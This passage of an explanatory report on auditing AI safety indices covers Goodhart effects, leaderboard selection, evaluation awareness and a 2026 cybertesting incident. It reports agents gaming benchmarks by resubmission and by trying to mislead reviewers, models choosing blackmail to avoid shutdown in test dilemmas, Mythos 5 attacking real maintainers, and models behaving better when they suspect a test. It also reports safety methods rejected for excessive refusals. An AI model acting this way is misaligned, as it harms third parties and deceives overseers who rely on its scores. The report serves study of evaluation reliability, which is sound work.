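P gets 13 points, Q 12, R 11 and S 6. If the auditor drops S, which ranks last, then R gets 8 points, Q 7 and P 6, which reverses their order. On four tests S had ranked below P and above R, which added a point each time to P's lead over R.

She could ignore points and compare the models two at a time, counting only which one wins on more tests, so that no third model affects the result. In this example, though, P beats R on four tests, R beats Q on five, and Q beats P on five, so no model beats both of the others.

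The simplest remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before testing, for example at 0% and 100% of items passed, and keep them there when new models are added. Liu and Ren plan to do this. They had scaled their third component by the 95th percentile of the eight models tested, which they call a design flaw because one extreme new model could change every model's score.

### Testing whether a ranking holds

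A good index maker does a sensitivity analysis, changing the doubtful choices one by one and checking how the ranking changes. The handbook recommends leaving out individual indicators, allowing for errors in the data, and trying other normalisations, weights and formulas. It also suggests publishing each country's rank with a range. Its worked example, an index of technological achievement, shows why one figure for the whole table isn't enough. Under five ways of setting the weights, Finland always came first or tied for first among 23 countries, while Norway ranged from 5th to 16th.

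*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that weights can matter very little. The researchers tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that require tools, and averaged nine measures, such as tool choice and the quality of the final answer. They then left out each measure in turn, balanced groups of measures against each other, and replaced the mean with the median.

Kendall's tau between the rankings never fell below 0.974. Tau is the share of pairs of models that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so at most one pair changed order between any two of the rankings compared.

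The ranking is stable partly because of which models were compared. Claude Opus 4.6 did at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine measures, so no choice of weights could put Sonnet ahead. The overall scores were also far apart, ranging from 0.412 to 0.788. Weights would affect the ranking more if the models were built to a similar standard but balanced strictness and helpfulness differently.

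Cao and colleagues didn't try the geometric mean or the minimum, but both can be calculated from their published scores. The geometric mean would also swap just one pair. The minimum would lower tau to about 0.81 and put GPT-5.4 first instead of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus's lowest score was 0.53, for the correctness of its final answers, which its average of 0.788 partly hid.

Compensation helps the weakest model too. Qwen-3.5-9B got perfect marks for efficiency and for avoiding duplicate tool calls, largely because it did so little. Those two marks make up more than half of its overall score.

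*DRYLAB-Bench* is evidence on the other side. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, measured how dangerous the protein mutations designed by 15 models were, using existing laboratory data for 30 tasks. They had to decide what score a refusal should get. Their main score puts each task on a common scale and counts a refusal as 0, the risk of an average mutation. They then moved that constant to 1.5 standard deviations below the average and compared the rankings before and after:

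| Metric | Rank correlation after the change |
|---|---|
| Average rank among measured mutations | 1.00 |
| Main score, on a common scale | 0.99 |
| Raw composite, in each task's own units | 0.73 |

The raw composite was the least stable because the tasks' units differ so much. On one task, the gap between the highest and lowest models was 25 units, 6.8 times the largest gap on any other task. The ranking on that task alone correlated at 0.87 with the raw ranking over all 30 tasks, so a task with a nominal weight of one thirtieth nearly decided the overall ranking. Wang and colleagues report the raw composite only for comparison.

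Scores can change even when the ranking doesn't. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 attempts, so moving the constant would take its main score from about 0 to about −1.4. That would make no difference to an auditor who only wants to know which model is the most dangerous, but it could change the decision of an auditor who had set a maximum acceptable score.

For reporting such checks, Liu and Ren are a good model to follow. They recalculated the ranking of their eight models under nine other rules and published every result, including these:

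| Rule | Kendall's tau with the published ranking | Model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.929 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.857 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| No adjustment for consistency | 0.857 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Stance component alone | 0.786 | Gemma-3-27B |
| Content component alone | 0.214 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The same four models ranked highest and the same two ranked lowest under every combination they tried. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under every combination, but they do not name a winner because the order of the top three depended on the weights. Fifth and sixth place also switched under several rules.

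All their combinations are weighted sums, but an equally weighted geometric mean of the three published components gives the same top four and bottom two. Their check on normalisation is weaker. The ranking didn't change when they replaced the 95th percentile with the maximum, but this raised the ceiling only from 0.199 to about 0.210. A new model with an extreme score could move the ceiling much further.

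### Whether weights or measurements cause more disagreement

Evidence from finance suggests that an index's measurements can matter much more than its weights, although debates tend to focus on the weights. Investors use ESG ratings to assess companies on environmental, social and governance issues, but rating agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

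To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They then split the disagreement between each pair of agencies into three parts. Scope is the disagreement from categories that only one agency covers. Measurement is the disagreement that remains on shared categories when both agencies' scores get the same weights. The rest is due to weights. Averaged over the 15 pairs, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

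The small share for weights is surprising because the agencies weighted categories differently. Two of them, KLD and Moody's, had no category in common among their three most important. The split between the other two causes, scope and measurement, is less certain. With another statistical method, they mattered equally, but weights still mattered little. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in others. This tendency explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Petrova and Burden's single judge model may have had the same tendency.

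FinTrace weakly supports the same conclusion. When Cao and colleagues had a different model judge the same work, tau fell to 0.949, as two pairs of models changed places instead of one. Safety benchmarks also give conflicting results on privacy because their prompts and scorers differ, and these differences arise before anyone chooses weights.

The 6% doesn't carry over directly to language models. It describes hundreds of companies, most of which differ in many ways, while an auditor often has to choose between two or three models with similar averages and opposite faults. Even with perfect measurements, the ranking of A, B and C would depend on the weights. But if two safety indices rate a model differently, the auditor should first compare their scores on the components they share. If those scores differ, agreeing on weights won't resolve the disagreement.

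## What happens when models are chosen or trained by the score

Flaws in its prompts, judges or weights can make an index misleading even if developers ignore it. Once approval or sales depend on the score, developers start to choose and train their models by it, and the score may stop tracking good behaviour. This is Goodhart's law, which covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four such mechanisms.

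### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart occurs because part of any score is random error. A developer who releases whichever version scored highest on an alignment index should therefore expect it to score lower on a second test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a score into a range where nobody has checked what it means. Among ordinary chatbots, a higher refusal rate on harmful requests may well go with more care in general. But a developer who keeps raising that rate will eventually have a chatbot that refuses to help with chemistry homework, and the assistant will then get worse as its score rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four forms, relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the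 difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Statisticians can correct for noise, but a sudden change in behaviour outside the observed range is harder to anticipate.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Scores go up on two different tests, but each test now predicts the other less well. The equivalent for an alignment index would be training a model to write in the apologetic style that some judges favour.

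Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a company that knows which jailbreaks an index contains could block only those wordings.

The forms of Goodhart's law often occur together and can look the same from outside. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing a form from its symptoms, because each one requires evidence of its own mechanism. Suppose a model scores 95 on an index and 85 on a fresh version of it. The 95 may have been luck, in which case more items would have made the score more reliable. If the company had instead blocked the known jailbreaks, adding more prompts of the same kind would only have made the misleading score look more precise.

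### Choosing the best of twenty versions

The regressional form is the only one that an auditor can calculate in advance. Suppose a developer scores 20 versions of a model once each and releases the top one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The part of this lead that is real depends on the reliability of the index:

expected real lead = reliability × measured lead

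*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this rule for normally distributed quality and noise. Gringras estimated a reliability of about 0.25 for an average of four safety benchmarks. At that reliability, only 0.47 of the 1.87 standard deviations reflects quality rather than noise.

Suppose the 20 versions average 80 index points with a standard deviation of 4. The highest-scoring version will get about 87.5, but its true level will be about 81.9. If the pass mark is 85, the developer has released a model that should have failed, without cheating or doing anything unusual.

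Publishing the 87.5 is a mistake, but choosing by the score was still worthwhile, because the winner is on average 1.9 points better than a version picked at random. Choosing with a perfect test would have gained 3.7 points. In general, selection with a noisy index achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the square root of the index's reliability. Here that share is one half.

The published score overstates the true level by more when the winner is chosen from more candidates. The best of 100 versions would score about 90 but have a true level of 82.5, so the overstatement grows from 5.6 points to 7.5.

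An index with excellent reliability can have the same problem, because only its reliability among the candidates matters. Versions of one model resemble each other much more than models from different companies do, while the noise in the test stays about the same. Suppose an index has a reliability of 0.9 across the market. If the true differences between a developer's own versions are a fifth as large as those across the market, the index's reliability among those versions is only about 0.26.

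The developer can fix this with little extra work by scoring the winner again on new items and publishing only the second result. On average, that result will be the true 81.9, because the developer didn't use it to choose the winner.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. The rating measures users' preferences, not safety, but luck affects selection in the same way.

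Chatbot Arena let some companies test many model versions privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions from academic groups and suspect that only certain companies knew about the option.

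Researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much luck alone could change its rating. One copy got 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company allowed to hide the lower rating would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap probably reflects both luck and a real difference between the versions.

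If these margins are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high. Choosing the top version certainly raises the reported rating, but the size of the increase is unclear. The paper's own simulation, which also lets the versions differ in quality, puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but at about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

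Private testing also gave companies more training data, since each version collected more user prompts. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve performance on other tasks.

Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their main recommendation, that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, is still reasonable. A developer who reports a safety index could similarly state how many versions it scored. Readers could then use that number and the index's reliability to estimate how much of the result is luck.

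### Pressure on the people who calculate the score

Others besides developers may want a particular result. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report was a composite index of business regulation that, in its later years, ranked about 190 economies on ten indicators. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. In 2013, an independent panel advised the Bank to "make a clean break" with ranking countries (Pryke and Davies, 2013, *A clean break from Doing Business rankings*), but the Bank continued to rank them.

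According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the World Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital in October 2017, and Chinese officials had complained that their country's rank did not reflect its reforms. The finished draft of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Senior staff asked for alternatives. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but management rejected this for political reasons. Counting only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai would have raised other countries as well.

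Finally, a small group looked for data points open to some "reasonable question" and changed three of them, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point, which put it back in 78th place.

Machen and colleagues report that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved in efforts to improve China's ranking, but they do not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva strongly denied the findings, according to the South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds 'pattern of government interference' in scrapped 'Doing Business'*. BusinessWorld quotes an external panel of economists who had heard of "multiple cases" in which governments pressured the lawyers and accountants who supplied the data.

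In September 2021 the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report, writing that trust in its research was vital. Its successor, Business Ready, still scores countries on ten topics, but the first edition gives no composite score or overall ranking (Site Selection, *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*).

The scandal is relevant because the staff had to change so little, though one case can't show how often this happens. They could defend at least one of the three changes on its own, since experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on loans. A safety index involves many similar judgment calls, such as whether a borderline answer counts as harmful or whether to exclude a scenario that didn't work properly. If a company calculates an index for its own model, the people who make those calls work for the same company as the people who want to release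 the model. Setting the rules before anyone sees the scores would remove much of the opportunity to manipulate them.

### How a held-out test wears out

A test is no longer held out once someone uses it to choose between models. Suppose a test has 500 items, and a developer tries 20 versions of a model that would each pass 90% of such items in the long run. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points, so the best version will score around 92.5% by chance. If the developer keeps that version, makes 20 small changes to it and tests again on the same items, some of the luck carries over and more is added. After enough rounds, the model does better on these 500 items than on new ones.

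A developer who sees only the total score, and none of the test items, still learns which changes raise it. Keeping prompts private, as MLCommons does with half of its prompts, stops a company from training on their wording, but a company that can submit many versions of a model can still choose the one that scores best.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train common failures out of small models. For each failure, they hid one benchmark from the agents, then used it to choose among the leading methods. They write that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set, and that their test was an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. They also warn that the best method's score on the benchmarks the agents could optimise is too high, because it is the best of roughly 150.

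Some agents worked out for themselves that luck could raise their scores. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer, but only resubmitting ever worked, and one resubmitted model reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

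### How the true score can fall as the proxy rises

Training puts more pressure on a score than selection does, since a developer can repeat a training step thousands of times. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of the effects of this pressure. They studied reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies.

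They then optimised a language model against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it gets higher proxy scores. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

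reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels them.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when the proxy score is used to pick from about 150 answers. The gold score is 0.75 with either about six answers or about 22,000. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think that picking from 22,000 answers was much better than picking from six.

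Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. But the experiment used models from the GPT-3 era, and the gold scores came from another model, so the shape of the curves is more informative than any particular number.

Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in true quality. With such noise, the real gain is a fixed share of the measured gain, so true quality should keep rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had another distribution or that other forms of Goodhart's law were involved.

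In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the proxy too far is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the proxy's errors. If very large errors are not rare enough, the highest scores belong mostly to cases where the proxy is badly wrong.

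*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model gives one of three answers, and the proxy combines true quality with an irrelevant feature that only the bad answer has much of.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Rank by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 2 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 3 |
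| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1 |

The proxy's score correlates with quality on ordinary output. Average quality is 0.74 without selection. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises it to 0.84, because good answers usually score higher than mediocre ones. But there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 answers will be bad, and a bad answer will get the highest score, so choosing from 100 lowers the average to 0.47. An auditor who checked the proxy on a few dozen ordinary answers might miss this problem.

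Recent experiments still find over-optimisation. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero, so training neither helped nor harmed the model. The proxy was deliberately crude, and a carefully built index should do better.

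Better proxies and other training methods don't remove the problem entirely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and in choosing among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it down, but each round helps less than the one before.

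### Training on cases like the test

One of Anthropic's alignment tests puts a model in a fictional dilemma in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well.

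This at first cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Including the assistant's ethical reasoning in the transcripts reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. Although training of this kind nearly eliminated misbehaviour on this test, it did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

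The researchers had more success with material that looked nothing like the test. In their "difficult advice" data, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Training on this data improved the test result by the same amount with 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) instead of about 85 million, and produced the best overall result on an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers was essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

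Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In others, its gains on the audit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. However, Anthropic designed the training, the test and the audit in those experiments, so the audit may miss the same problems as the training. Even so, the audit's disagreement with the test is more informative than another good score on the test would be, because the audit could have agreed.

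### Faults that standard tests stop showing

A developer can also improve a model's test results without training on anything like the test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may begin to lie, praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers tried three common interventions and found that each could leave the fault in place under certain conditions.

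One intervention is to dilute the bad data with good data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data, the rate rose to 25.0%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were still 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

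The cue can be innocuous. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good conversations afterwards didn't reliably remove the fault either. After 10,000 such examples, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code data. The third intervention, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave generally. It also worked on standard questions, but instructions similar to the one used in training, even some with the opposite meaning, could bring the misbehaviour back.

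All three interventions usually reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present, so Dubiński and colleagues don't advise against them. They also planted the faults deliberately, using far more bad data than a careful developer would let through. But real training data normally mixes bad examples with good ones, and they tested such a mixture. An index of standard questions would give the GPT-4o model above a nearly perfect score. To catch the fault, an auditor would need prompts that resemble the bad training data, and an outsider usually doesn't know what that data contained.

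### When training on the score works

Chen and colleagues provide the most encouraging results on the other side. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they optimised a composite index of three to five benchmarks. Its components were the shares of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

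share = (score − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They never saw the test items, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data. An automatic check disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

The gains held up fairly well. For each of the ten failures, the method that scored highest on the index also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure in the automated audits, which ran for up to five turns of conversation. They also worked when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

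The hidden benchmarks were fairly close to those in the index, however. Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as its counterparts there, and for power-seeking and privacy they used another part of the same benchmark. They regard lying under pressure and lying on a user's instructions as different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not fix the other. Anthropic's audit in *Teaching Claude Why* covered a much wider range of misbehaviour, which may partly explain why training on the blackmail dilemmas failed there.

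The number of benchmarks mattered too. When the agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same failure. Three more teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the ones they hadn't seen was close to zero.

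These single-benchmark experiments also show that, without a check on needless refusals, choosing by score would have favored methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the agents' methods that the researchers rejected for this reason achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. One rejected method left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

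Optimising a proxy therefore seems to improve its target as long as the easiest way to raise the score is to fix the behaviour. Using several benchmarks from different sources makes shortcuts harder, because a shortcut has to work on all of them. Checking for side effects rules out some of the remaining shortcuts, but only those with side effects large enough for the check to detect. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the ability to follow instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. These methods still passed the check because its samples were too small to establish a drop of that size.

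It also matters how far the optimisation goes. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers audited methods from different positions in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer:

| Position by index score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half of the index scores. Above the middle, a better index score predicted little about the audit result. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per failure and offer several explanations, including that small models may have reached the limit of what they can learn. The audit score did not clearly fall at the top, unlike the scores in the reward model experiments. But a developer could reasonably stop optimising once a separate audit stops improving,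 even if the index is still rising.

That separate audit has to be kept out of training. In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising for the automated audit itself, so the 65% is only weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

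## What the score means when a model recognises the test

Keeping a test out of training stops a developer from fitting a model to it, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Auditors use scores to predict how a model will behave in use, and this recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make the prediction too favourable.

### Two failure rates in one score

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share p of its sessions. Then

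measured rate = p × rate when recognised + (1 − p) × rate when not recognised

In an invented example, a model recognises 96% of its test sessions as tests (p = 0.96). It misbehaves in 0.5% of those sessions and 5% of the others, so the measured rate is 0.68%, about a seventh of the rate in unrecognised sessions. In real use the model would seldom suspect a test, so users would see misbehaviour in close to 5% of sessions.

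A measured rate of 0.68% fits other explanations too. The model might misbehave in 0.68% of sessions whether or not it recognises the test. Or it might misbehave in 17% of the sessions where it doesn't recognise the test and in none of the sessions where it does. An auditor who knows only the measured rate and p can't tell which explanation is true.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. An older model with the same two rates, 0.5% when it recognises a test and 5% when it doesn't, would have a measured rate of 4.9% if it recognised only 2% of its tests. Its successor would look seven times as safe without behaving any better in either case.

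If the auditor can tell which sessions the model recognised, she can calculate the two rates separately. But only 40 of 1,000 sessions would be unrecognised, and two failures among those 40 give a rate of 5% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 17%). Those 40 sessions may also contain milder scenarios than the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy. In a composite index, p can therefore differ between components, and it may be highest for the most serious ones.

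### How often models suspect a test

The highest recent figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't conflict with the 43% that cheema cites for the same model's automated audit. The tests were different. A model can also wonder whether it is being tested and then carry on as before, and the 43% counts only transcripts where internal readings connected awareness to a choice.

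Estimates of p also depend on where researchers look. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, used a judge model to search Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning for mentions of testing. The judge found them in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries, so an auditor who sees only summaries might miss about half of them. In a UK AISI experiment, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards about the purpose, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate could be between 2% and 45%, or outside that range.

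*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes among the limitations of its risk report.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

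None of these figures shows that suspicion changed what a model did. Testing that requires varying the model's awareness while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* did this by adding a note to every prompt that told the model it was in an evaluation designed to test its behaviour. The note made models mention testing more often and greatly reduced their bias.

The researchers conclude that hidden awareness probably didn't cause the bias in the ordinary runs, because a model that had already recognised the test would not have reacted to the note. The result also means the test could understate the bias of a model that recognised it without a note. It is hard to say by how much, because the note may work partly as a hint to behave well, which would make its effect larger than that of recognising the test unaided.

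cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for this consistency. An index maker could measure it by running each component with and without such a note and publishing both scores.

### The July incident and its replays

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge that involved finding a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world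 harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It also reports that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's general-release models.

Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for UK AISI. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it simulated tools and an edited summary of its earlier work. The edits added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

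With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An index based on what the model says about harm would have improved with each clarification while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

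Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

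An auditor shouldn't assume that a model has recognised a test just because it mentions a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that such mentions also occur in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work is real. They recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

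The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
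| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often when it's easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for not attacking. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

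If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised the test and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, then by the mixture formula it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. That is high but possible, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion in 96% of cases and models can recognise a test without mentioning it. But if better training had cut the attack rate in unrecognised runs to 6%, recognition in 95% of runs would be enough. A combination of the two seems more plausible than recognition alone, but we can't tell from the attack rate how much each contributed.

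According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' better behaviour. More runs of the same scenarios won't settle this. It would take scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests, or pairs of scenarios that differ only in how much they look like a test.

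Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it wouldn't do elsewhere. UK AISI's separate report on the model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), accepts that this may have driven some of the attacks, but still finds the behaviour concerning. The attacks broke the limits of the task whether or not the targets were real. Even so, the 32% figure may be too high as a forecast of real use.

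### More realistic tests

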